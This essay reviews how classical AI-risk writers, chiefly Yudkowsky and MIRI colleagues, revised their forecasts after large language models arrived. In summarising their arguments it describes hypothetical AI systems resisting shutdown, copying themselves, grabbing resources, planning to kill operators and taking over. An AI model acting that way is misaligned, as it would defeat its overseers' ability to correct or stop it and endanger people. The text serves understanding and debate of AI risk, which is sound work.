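# How Classical AI-Risk Proponents Publicly Updated After the Success of Large Language Models

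## What the classical AI-risk writers expected before ChatGPT

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. For two decades, he and a small circle of other writers argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity while pursuing some goal that had little to do with people. They developed this argument when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within a couple of years similar systems were writing software and answering examination questions in most subjects, while showing little sign of lasting goals of their own. Several members of the circle have since said publicly which claims they updated on, meaning they now consider them more or less probable, and which they did not. Those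 statements are hard to judge without knowing what the writers had claimed before.

Yudkowsky wrote most of the early essays and in 2009 started LessWrong, the web forum where much of the debate took place. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, restated the argument for a wider audience. Rob Bensinger handled MIRI's communications and often explained its views in public comment threads. Some important versions of the argument came from people outside MIRI, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

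### The argument by 2021

Yudkowsky condensed the case in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), and its core was unchanged eight years later. One premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals vary independently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argued that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. A common objection was that a clever enough machine would understand what is right and therefore do it. Bostrom replied that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Soares answered a similar objection in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He granted that a sufficiently intelligent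 machine would work out what people want, but denied that it would act on that knowledge unless its makers had built it to.

The orthogonality thesis implies only that an AI could have a bad goal. Yudkowsky argued that a bad goal was likely, because human values are complicated and getting them nearly right is not enough. He compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him.

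The MIRI writers also expected a capable problem-solver to have consequentialist agency, which means choosing actions for their expected effects and steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. Such an agent could be dangerous without having a hostile goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, because it could not win games while switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom generalised this into instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and resist changes to its goals. He noted that the reason for self-preservation, for instance, depends on the agent's goal extending some way into the future, and that an agent might sometimes change its own goals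 deliberately, for example so that others could trust it in a bargain. Yudkowsky accepted that one could in principle build a machine whose preferences rule out a particular harm, but he objected that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying machine with known, stable preferences at all.

The prospect of a fast takeoff, or "foom", made the problem urgent. This is a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. In the 2013 theses, the mechanism is self-improvement: a machine that can rewrite its own algorithms, or buy or steal computing power, gets smarter and uses the gain to get smarter again, which leaves its makers little time to notice and correct a fault. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a long dispute on the subject between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that capabilities would scale so abruptly. Yudkowsky did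 not claim to know where the threshold lay. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open question, and *New report*, the outline that accompanied it, lists the minimal conditions for a foom as a "great open uncertainty".

In a discussion published in 2021, Yudkowsky admitted to the AI-safety researcher Richard Ngo that while arguing with Hanson he had overlooked a duller route to rapid progress, which was using 10,000 specialised chips on a problem without any self-improvement. He said he had always used self-improvement to explain how a machine would go far beyond people once it was good enough, not how machines would reach the human level. He still held that a sufficiently smart machine outside human control will "foom", or rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability.

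People who took these steps seriously could still disagree widely about the odds of catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, set out a version of the argument in six premises, gave them rough probabilities and put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%. Yudkowsky found such numbers unhelpful. When Ngo pressed him for the chance that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity, he would say only that it was less than 10%, in large part because people were so badly prepared to use a miracle if one arrived.

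### Why hard problems seemed to call for goals

Ngo doubted that strong problem-solving brings goal pursuit with it, and he and Yudkowsky spent most of their first sessions on that claim. Their conversations began on 5 September 2021 on Discord, a chat service, with Soares as moderator. Ngo had already written a report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Filan later interviewed him about the report and the conversations in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). In a preface to the logs, Yudkowsky asked summarisers not to present any single point as his main one, because his arguments depended on where the other person had got stuck. The following account therefore describes how he answered Ngo.

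Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable machine, meaning getting it to pursue what its makers intend, looked very hard, but he doubted that people would have to do it without help from AI. He thought a system trained mostly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery humans use to pursue goals. It might understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent, and it could then do a good part of the alignment research before anything lethal existed.

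Yudkowsky replied with a description of what a hard problem is. There is a large space of possible actions. One function takes an action to its result, and another gives the result a score. Solving the problem means finding an action *a* for which

score(result(*a*))

is high. Feelings, consciousness and love of power appear nowhere in this. A cat fits it, since the cat ends up with the mouse from many different starting positions, so something in the animal must be selecting movements by where they lead. A mathematician fits it too, because she proves one lemma in order to reach the next. Yudkowsky expected that training strong enough to produce a very good solver for one such problem would tend to produce a solver that works on others. Nobody, he said, could train a system to drive red cars superbly and leave it without the basic ability to drive blue ones. His precedent was human evolution: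 chipping flint handaxes and outwitting the neighbours shaped the brains that later built nuclear power plants, though no ancestor had ever gained anything from a power plant.

Ngo thought the precedent of human evolution was misleading, because humans evolved in bodies, in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded seeking power. The genome also carries too little information to pass on what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, and Ngo took this to be one reason why people are as agentic as they are. Training a network on mathematical or scientific questions applies far less of that pressure. He imagined an agent that runs experiments well for hours or days but loses track of its work after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory. He cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for his view,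 since it managed a range of reasoning tasks "while still not being very agentic".

Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow system with a vast memory and a deep search might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, in a form that a computer can check, without ever becoming a general agent. He did not extend this to experimental science, where the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to tell them apart. He also did not think that proving theorems would help much, because he thought somebody would have to use the first powerful system for a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building a lethal system, and he could think of no pivotal act that consisted of proving theorems.

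Ngo then suggested separating planning from acting, with a machine that only writes plans for people to read. An example Soares used in 2015, adapted to such a machine, shows why this did not reassure the MIRI side. Suppose someone asks the machine for the plan that would rid the world of cancer soonest, and it compares many plans by the date on which the last case disappears. A plan that relies on volunteers and careful trials takes decades. One that kidnaps people for experiments is faster, and one that also prevents anyone from interrupting the work is more certain to finish. Because the score counts only the date, the most harmful of these plans ranks highest, even though the machine has no wish to harm anyone and may have no interest in whether the plan is carried out.

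Yudkowsky made the same point with an example that involves no mind, asking Ngo to picture a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. He said that killing the programmers would yield more paperclips, and that this is "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers!" One speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post about the exchange, likewise says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that it is a mistake to locate it in the AI that makes the decisions. Shah (2022), summarising the logs for an alignment newsletter, took the claim to be that consequentialist search is the simplest way to get world-changing plans, and so probably the one developers will find first.

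Soares interjected that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, and had already conceded that a planner that considers only hypothetical situations would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he argued that a single command would connect such a planner to the world. Ngo finally asked whether, for systems only somewhat beyond human ability, training could tilt the effort so that 99% went into the task and 1% into manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

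They did not settle their disagreement, much of which was about how far above human level a system can go before general, goal-directed search takes over. Neither man had a measurement to offer. Yudkowsky said more than once that he could not fully convey his reasons, and that readers would need something like homework exercises to see the pattern he saw. That is a real weakness in the case as he left it, because an outsider cannot check an intuition. He also said that his model ruled out "very very little" in principle, and that his concern was with what developers would build first using something like current methods. A safe and brilliant non-agent would have surprised him without contradicting any law he had stated.

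### The road they expected

This view of intelligence came with a view of how people would build it. Soares wrote in 2015 that general intelligence presumably consists of several cognitive faculties and their interactions, and that because evolution had produced the human version so recently, "a relatively short list of key insights" might be enough to build it. He described a finished system in which one part predicts what the universe would look like after each possible action and another compares those outcomes and chooses the action with the best one. *MIRI's Approach* used the working assumption that people would write smarter-than-human AI as new software, from scratch, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had separate headings for world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty.

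By 2021 Yudkowsky knew that large networks generalised better than he had once argued they would, but he still expected AGI to require further discoveries. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his phrase for gaining capability by enlarging the same kind of neural network, would not by itself turn a successor of GPT-3 into a true AGI. Part of his reason was that GPT-3 could not be made more capable by running it with more computing time. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, looks further ahead when given more computing time, and he expected the lethal system to be adjustable in the same way. He refused to say in print what he thought was missing because he thought a correct answer would help people build AGI, which may have been prudent but left his readers with little to test.

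Yudkowsky expected AI to stay near human level only briefly. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, had opened with the novelist Vernor Vinge's answer when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". In September 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that could destroy the world if someone turned it up. He thought it quite possible that the world would end before self-driving cars reached the mass market.

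In another of the 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein, which Yudkowsky had long regarded as tiny on the scale of possible minds. He now thought it a little wider, because DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional strength to beating everyone. Still, he said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time alongside machines that converse like people and are ambitious enough to run companies but are not much good at science. Earlier, he had said that the history of AI would probably contain odd thresholds, as human history had. Ngo replied that people would do whatever the machines could not yet do, which ought to smooth out any sudden jump. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this, and said it was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until AGI could bypass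 the human economy altogether. He also guessed that training without much general intelligence would stop making progress somewhere below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

### How a language model is made

The systems that challenged these expectations are trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters; GPT-3 had 175 billion. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would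 have reduced the penalty, and the cycle repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens. The network learns grammar, geography and arithmetic as far as they help with prediction, without programmers writing them in. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that developers grow these systems.

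After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If given a question, it may add three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. Typically, people first write sample answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of the model's own answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The developers use that network's score as a reward when they train the language model further, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained on the sample answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way. In ordinary use the model's parameters then stay fixed, so it does not learn from one conversation to the next.

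Very little of this resembles the agent in MIRI's argument. In pretraining, the text already exists and the model's guess cannot change what comes next, so training never rewards the model for bringing anything about in the world. A pretrained model has the predictor that Soares described in 2015 but not the part that ranks outcomes. When Ngo offered the visual cortex as an example of impressive thinking that recognises patterns without searching for high-scoring results, Yudkowsky agreed, and added that no whole animal is made of only visual cortex. RLHF complicates the contrast somewhat because it rewards a result, a person's approval, and Yudkowsky had told Ngo that selecting plans by whether humans approve them is still steering towards an outcome. But early RLHF usually rewarded a single answer in a conversation, so it gave the model little practice in pursuing an aim over days or weeks.

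## What they said surprised them about language model capability

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and most of the public concessions about capability date from that year. The model wrote, programmed and answered exam questions far better than GPT-3, and outsiders guessed that OpenAI had achieved this mostly by using more computing power on the same kind of network. Yudkowsky had recorded some of his expectations for GPT-4 in 2021, so they can be compared with what he later said had surprised him.

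### What Yudkowsky expected in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued about the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality". He expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level and then to improve themselves. He thought larger networks, familiar training methods and simple ways of letting a model compute for longer on each problem would bring steady gains in theorem-proving, learning new skills and AI research within five years. He expected only "crappy versions" of each by then.

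Yudkowsky would not give a comparable list. He thought most of the near future was unpredictable, and said it was possible that the last phase would begin in 2022 and be over by 2024, which he described as an expression of ignorance. He did offer one guess, without a date. Despite his doubts about stacking more layers, he thought, judging by the text GPT-3 produced, that it must already contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, and that a network of about its size could do so once somebody found the right way to train it.

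The best record of what Yudkowsky expected from GPT-4 in particular is a discussion from 22 September 2021 in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He and Carl Shulman, a researcher whose views had a large influence on Open Philanthropy's, tried to estimate how much more powerful the next model's training would be. Yudkowsky started from GPT-3's training cost of $12 million and supposed that by May 2022, two years after its release, somebody ought to be willing to spend ten times as much. He also assumed that better algorithms would make each dollar go four times as far, for a total factor of forty. Shulman cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every sixteen months, or grew by a factor of about 2.8 over two years, and Yudkowsky revised his total to thirty.

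Shulman and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a thirtyfold increase would achieve. Shulman relied on scaling laws, which relate a language model's average prediction penalty to the computing power used to train it. When both are plotted on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line. Shulman said that such laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him confident about the next couple but not about another ten. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be "terribly surprised" if GPT-4's benchmark results stayed on the line and it still did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He compared this to Moore's Law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, he said, yet people had kept the law's graphs looking steady by changing what they plotted.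 Shulman answered that human judgments of how sensible a model sounds had tracked the benchmarks well, and he expected that to continue.

Yudkowsky said a disappointing GPT-4 would not astonish him, which is weaker than predicting one. He also said the trend was more likely to break somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but this did not commit him to a forecast, because the longer range includes the shorter one.

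A comment posted in late 2021 beneath the published discussion with Christiano goes further. It appears to be Yudkowsky's, though the conversation with Shulman is firmer evidence of what he thought because its log names each speaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had indicated that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3. The commenter guessed that "Stack More Layers just basically stopped scaling in real output quality" at GPT-3's level. The commenter argued that OpenAI could easily have afforded a network ten times the size, so if it was not building one, the likely reason was that a larger network would not produce much better output.

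The same comment left open the possibility that GPT-4 would do as well as the trend implied on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The guess was that better prediction would stop producing noticeably better writing and reasoning. Others in the thread objected that Altman had also said GPT-4 would use much more computing power, which is what one would expect if scaling still worked and OpenAI had found a better use for the money than a bigger network. One person conceded in reply that this, if true, would be a "very different" and "unnerving" development. Inferring a technical limit from a company's choice of model size was weak reasoning, and people could soon test the guess more directly on GPT-4 itself.

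Yudkowsky had already given some credit to Christiano and to Dario Amodei, who had led much of the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. When Cotra asked why GPT-3's large improvement over GPT-2, with little change in architecture, did not count in Christiano's favour, Yudkowsky said he considered it "noticeable evidence for Dario's view and for Paul's view". He added that the two had made narrower predictions than he had about how well GPT-3 would work. He continued comparing the evidence for his view and Christiano's that autumn, in the series of conversations that he and Ngo had opened. On 19 October he posted a result that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", and on 3 November he cited EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, as a result that would falsify Christiano's view if the reports about it were true.

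Others had more confidence in scaling. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued since GPT-3 that larger networks would keep gaining abilities, reported in his 2022 follow-up *scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent". Yudkowsky later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Gwern had been closer to right than he himself had been. But *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a LessWrong post written before GPT-4 came out, reports him as saying privately that some later GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to AI that threatens humanity's existence. By then MIRI had started its own work on language models with the Visible Thoughts Project.

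### What he conceded in 2023

Yudkowsky made his main concessions in two long interviews soon after GPT-4 appeared. One was with Lex Fridman, titled *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. The other was with Dwarkesh Patel, recorded the day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's call to halt large training runs.

Yudkowsky told Patel that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" the point he had thought the approach behind it would reach. He told Fridman that he had expected a series of discoveries, including the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. He thought people would stack transformers up, then somebody would make a final discovery, and the result would be more clearly a general intelligence. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably taken GPT-3's architecture and ended up with GPT-4 by "throwing 20 times as much compute at it". He called the result "maybe just barely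 a general intelligence". He was guessing about both the unchanged architecture and the factor of twenty, since OpenAI had not published the details.

A LessWrong commenter pointed out that GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as GPT-2, which differed only a little from the first GPT. Cotra had made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 2021. The development that surprised Yudkowsky in 2023 had therefore already happened at least once, and he had acknowledged it at the time but had not expected it to happen again to the same degree.

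**One general network.** Yudkowsky also told Patel that in 2012 he would not have picked out large language models as "the way". MIRI's older writing had assumed several separate faculties, but by 2023 a single network that learned mainly by predicting text could translate, program and pass exams. He did not say that this route to general ability would lead all the way to superintelligence without further changes.

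As late as 2021, he had expected AI to stay near human ability only briefly. He later said he had come to expect "a bit more" that it would linger there, with strange consequences. He told Patel that GPT-4 was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been visualising. He added that language models were more uncannily semi-human than he could fairly have predicted in 2012 from what he knew then.

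In the Fridman interview, Yudkowsky said only that AI systems were staying near human level longer than he had pictured. One LessWrong commenter read this as admitting that recent progress looked more like slow takeoff, and less like fast takeoff, than he had expected. That is a reasonable inference about the years up to 2023. But the remark leaves open how quickly AI would advance once it could do AI research better than people, and his belief in fast takeoff was mostly about that later stage.

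**Language before science.** In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's level of language ability "so early", for instance before it could match people in general science. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI", though he was conceding this only for himself and Yudkowsky, not for everyone at MIRI. He rejected the inference that alignment must therefore be easy, because in his view MIRI had never thought the difficulty lay in getting a machine to understand language or human wishes.

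The 2021 conversations show why the order in which AI gained abilities mattered. If Yudkowsky had been right that fluent and ambitious machines would soon be good scientists too, people would have had little time to talk to an AI, sell it and study it before it became dangerous. In 2023 hundreds of millions of people could talk to machines that wrote well but made elementary mistakes in research. AI was now both a homework aid and a source of concern about what it might do to the world, and the older writing had offered little guidance for that situation.

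### His explanation of the mistake

Yudkowsky told Patel that he had done a "failure review" and thought he could, to some extent, have predicted that he would make this sort of mistake. AI was always going to acquire its abilities in some order, he said, but it is much easier to imagine the endpoint, where a machine has all of them, than a stage where it has only some. He had spent too little time thinking about the partial stages, and he called this a bias.

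This plausibly explains two of the concessions. A person who thinks mainly about a finished superintelligence will think little about a system that writes good essays but cannot run a laboratory, and may not ask how long such systems will last. The explanation fits the surprise about scaling less well. Whether larger networks would keep getting noticeably better was a question about the next step of a particular method, and Yudkowsky had discussed it with Shulman in terms of dollars, doublings and benchmark graphs. He was wrong, to the extent he committed to an answer, because he trusted the trend less than Shulman did.

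Patel then asked Yudkowsky how his model of intelligence itself had changed, and he answered, "Very little." This fits the account of hard problems he had given Ngo in 2021. That account had ruled out very little, and a better predictor of text did not contradict it. He still expected that a machine good enough at predicting people who plan would have to be able to plan.

A sceptic can reasonably object that if the theory ruled out almost nothing about language models, neither their success nor their failure could have been much evidence about whether it was true. Christiano had complained about this in 2021. He guessed that where he and Yudkowsky disagreed, Yudkowsky was worse at predicting progress in machine learning, and said GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He also admitted that nobody could say who had been wrong unless both of them stated their predictions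 beforehand, and said he had joined the discussion to get Yudkowsky to make some, so that they could have a better version of the argument in five years.

### Updating in the same direction

By 2023, neural networks had surprised Yudkowsky several times, each time by doing better than he expected. In January 2016, after DeepMind announced that its Go program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player, he wrote on Facebook that this was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov or self-driving cars. Later that year he wrote that AlphaGo's existence was still "blowing my mind", and that it was terrifying that people could use so much computing power and find that their training methods worked at all. Bostrom had also projected slower progress. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he extrapolated from the progress of Go programs that they might beat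 the human world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

People's memories of who was surprised are not very reliable, including Yudkowsky's. In the 2021 discussion he recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and he used this as evidence that its win had surprised careful people. A commenter checked the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and found that it had the chance at 65% the day before the first game.

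When he discussed GPT-4 with Fridman, Yudkowsky said that he had noticed it going further than he expected and now expected further updates in the same direction, because otherwise he would be predictably updating the same way every time. The idea is simple, but the reasoning behind it takes a little arithmetic. Suppose, before GPT-4, a forecaster gives an 80% chance to "scaling stalls" and 20% to "scaling continues". Suppose also that a strong GPT-4 has a probability of 0.1 if scaling stalls, since a company might find some other improvement, and 0.8 if it continues. The overall chance of a strong GPT-4 is then

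0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24.

OpenAI releases GPT-4 and it is strong. Two thirds of that 24% came from the case in which scaling continues, so the forecaster's belief in continued scaling should rise to

0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%.

If the same two probabilities apply to the next model, the chance that it also impresses is now

0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ 57%,

up from 24%. A forecaster who admits that GPT-4 was a surprise and then goes back to giving its successor a 24% chance has not really updated. If the successor impresses too, belief in continued scaling rises to about 94%, and the chance for the model after that to about 76%.

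Before GPT-4, the forecaster gave a 76% chance that it would turn out weak, in which case their belief in continued scaling would have fallen from 20% to about 5%. Averaging the two possible results gives 0.24 × 67% + 0.76 × 5%, which is 20% again. A large rise was unlikely and a small fall was likely, so the forecaster could not expect their belief to rise on average. Forecasters who know that the next piece of evidence will probably raise their estimate, and that any fall would be no larger than the rise, should already have raised it. A run of surprises in one direction is therefore embarrassing for a forecaster, although a short run can still be bad luck.

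These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how much Yudkowsky should have moved. In 2021 he gave no probability that scaling would stall, and what he said to Shulman is compatible with thinking GPT-4 was quite likely to impress. He also argued against reading too much into successes. He told Cotra that someone who says a trend will surely continue collects "a few pennies in front of the steamroller", because each success gains them little credibility and one failure loses them a lot. Suppose a believer in scaling had given GPT-4 a 95% chance of success, and a sceptic had given it 60%. Success then favours the believer by only 1.6 to 1, whereas failure would have favoured the sceptic by 8 to 1. How much GPT-4 should have changed Yudkowsky's mind therefore depends on a probability he never stated.

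His forecasts after GPT-4 were more open-ended than before. He told Fridman he was trying "not to be wrong in the same way that I've been wrong before", and that GPT-5 might more clearly be a general intelligence. He told Patel that it had been very hard to predict how quickly language models gain ability as developers make them larger and train them on more text, and that he did not know what GPT-5 would be like. He agreed that the world would more likely than not survive GPT-5, but gave no figure for the remaining risk.

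### Why he thought it was bad news

Yudkowsky described GPT-4's success as grim because its developers had gained capability while gaining less insight into what they were building. If progress had come through the discoveries he expected, each step would have given people an idea to study. Knowing why a planner worked, for example, might help them work out what it would aim at and where to intervene. With scaling, a company can get new abilities by spending more on the same training process, without knowing how the network produces them. The lack of understanding that already worried him would then grow as the systems became more powerful.

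He also thought the success of scaling left less room for delay. Patel suggested waiting to call for a halt until something like GPT-6, when the public would have more reason to be alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that by then businesses might have built GPT-4.5 into everything, making it politically and technically harder to stop. Even a fixed limit on the computing power in a training run would not freeze progress, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of the same computation. If the limit started from a stronger model, there would be less time before better algorithms alone made AI dangerous.

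Patel objected that Yudkowsky seemed to treat every outcome as bad news. Progress through deep new ideas would have supported Yudkowsky's old picture of a sudden and dangerous breakthrough, but progress through scale also made him more pessimistic. Patel then asked whether developers were better off training AI on human text than producing it in some Machiavellian contest for survival. Yudkowsky agreed that they were, perhaps by a factor of ten, but said this meant "0% instead of 0%". He counts some developments as good news, but thinks they make little difference because he started from such a low chance of success.

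Yudkowsky's position is partly defensible. If he thought GPT-4's strength was bad news, then to be consistent he had to think a weak GPT-4 would have been good news. He might have thought so because a stall would have given people more time and supported his view that the remaining steps required ideas somebody might choose not to publish. Patel heard about only one of the two possible results because only one happened. The defence would be more persuasive if Yudkowsky had said beforehand how each result would change his estimate, but in 2021 he mostly declined to make forecasts of that kind.

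Shulman suggested in 2021 that the world would look more like the one Yudkowsky expected if graphs of progress in automated programming, or on the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition, showed huge sudden jumps. These would have to come from one team's discovery, with an effect much larger than the transformer's, and not from greater spending. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but added that he was not predicting them for the next three years specifically. He later described GPT-4 as an improvement that came from spending more on a familiar design. This is some evidence for Christiano and Shulman's view of how progress happens, even though Yudkowsky may have found GPT-4 more alarming than they did.

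### When MIRI expects smarter-than-human AI

MIRI's writers have usually avoided giving dates, and their statements about timing take different forms, so it is hard to measure how far GPT-4 moved them. Yudkowsky had a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about the world ending by 2030. In January 2017 he said the bet was partly a joke, but that when he had imagined what he might get out of it, having the world last until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask. In 2021, responding to Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. One of his reasons was that AI had plausibly come further in the 50 years since 1970 than it still had to go.

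The main statement since GPT-4 is in MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, posted on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. MIRI says it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human "in the next year or two", and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Soares's 85% covered a period of 49 years and applied to AGI, a lower bar than AI that exceeds every human. The later statement therefore implies considerably shorter timelines, though it gives no percentage.

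MIRI now combines part of the 2023 concession with the older view of takeoff. It expects weak AI systems to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", which fits GPT-4 and its successors much better than the idea of a machine that passes through human level all at once. But it still expects stronger systems to spend little time at the level of the best human scientists. One reason is that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Another is that AI has progressed quickly in narrower fields. According to MIRI, Go programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In 2021, Yudkowsky had said that roughly the same climb took a couple of years.

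MIRI would not rule out an AI more capable than any human within a "year or two", a period that ends in February 2027, counting from the first publication. If no such AI exists by then, that will be only weak evidence against MIRI, which never called such an early arrival likely. MIRI's remark about two decades is easier to test, but that period does not end until 2045.

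## Why the surprise did not change their conclusion

Yudkowsky's concessions about GPT-4 did not change his main conclusion. In 2025, he and his colleagues at MIRI still thought that if anyone built a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, humanity would go extinct. Critics saw this as stubbornness. MIRI replied that it had not based its expectation of catastrophe on any of the beliefs it had given up.

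This defence relies on a point about evidence. Learning that a belief is false should weaken a conclusion only as far as the conclusion rested on that belief. Let A be the claim that a superintelligence will be very hard to align, and let B be the belief that machines will not grasp what people value until they are already superintelligent. The probability of A is

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B),

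where P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. GPT-4 made B look false, so suppose a pessimist's confidence in B drops from 80% to 5%. If this pessimist gives A a 95% chance when B is true and 90% when it is false, the overall probability of A falls only from 94% to about 90%. If they thought early understanding would make alignment much easier, and gave A only 50% when B is false, the same news takes them from 86% to about 52%.

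These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that GPT-4 bears on A only through B, but they illustrate the disagreement. Although both sides agree that machines came to grasp human values surprisingly early, they disagree about how much of MIRI's pessimism had depended on this not happening.

### The outcome pump

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong writer who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued for a large revision. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023), he quoted older MIRI writing, including a well-known thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

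In the thought experiment, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you cannot reach her, but you own an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It does not understand English, so you identify your mother with a photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets your condition. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

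Each new rule leaves other disastrous ways to satisfy the wish, because you care about much more than your mother's location, including her health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things you would never think to list. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality, which he thought was finite but large.

Barnett thought MIRI's older writing had presented two problems as hard. One was specifying what people want precisely enough for a machine to maximise it safely, which MIRI called value identification or value specification. The other was making a machine care about that specification. He argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving value identification, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually followed a user's intent rather than their literal words. He thought developers would soon be able to describe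 an outcome to a successor, ask whether it was good, and treat the answer as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment.

He did not accuse MIRI of having believed that AI would fail to understand people. He said so several times, and later added a note at the top of the post asking readers not to interpret it that way. His argument required more than understanding, since a machine that understood human values could lie about them or refuse to answer. He was impressed that GPT-4 would state its judgments openly when asked.

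A year later, Barnett said his wording had been careless and restated the point. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly imagined giving a general AI a subtly wrong goal, which it would pursue rigidly with terrible results. In his view, language models were already general AIs, and they usually did not behave like that.

### Predicting values and pursuing them

Yudkowsky replied beneath the 2023 post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting anything in particular into its preferences, the goals that select its actions. Because human values are complicated, he argued, there is more to get in and more that can go wrong. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine might need bearings, but better ones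 should not make anyone much more hopeful about building it. He admitted that MIRI had not worded its older explanations to prevent this misreading, because nobody there had expected something like GPT-4.

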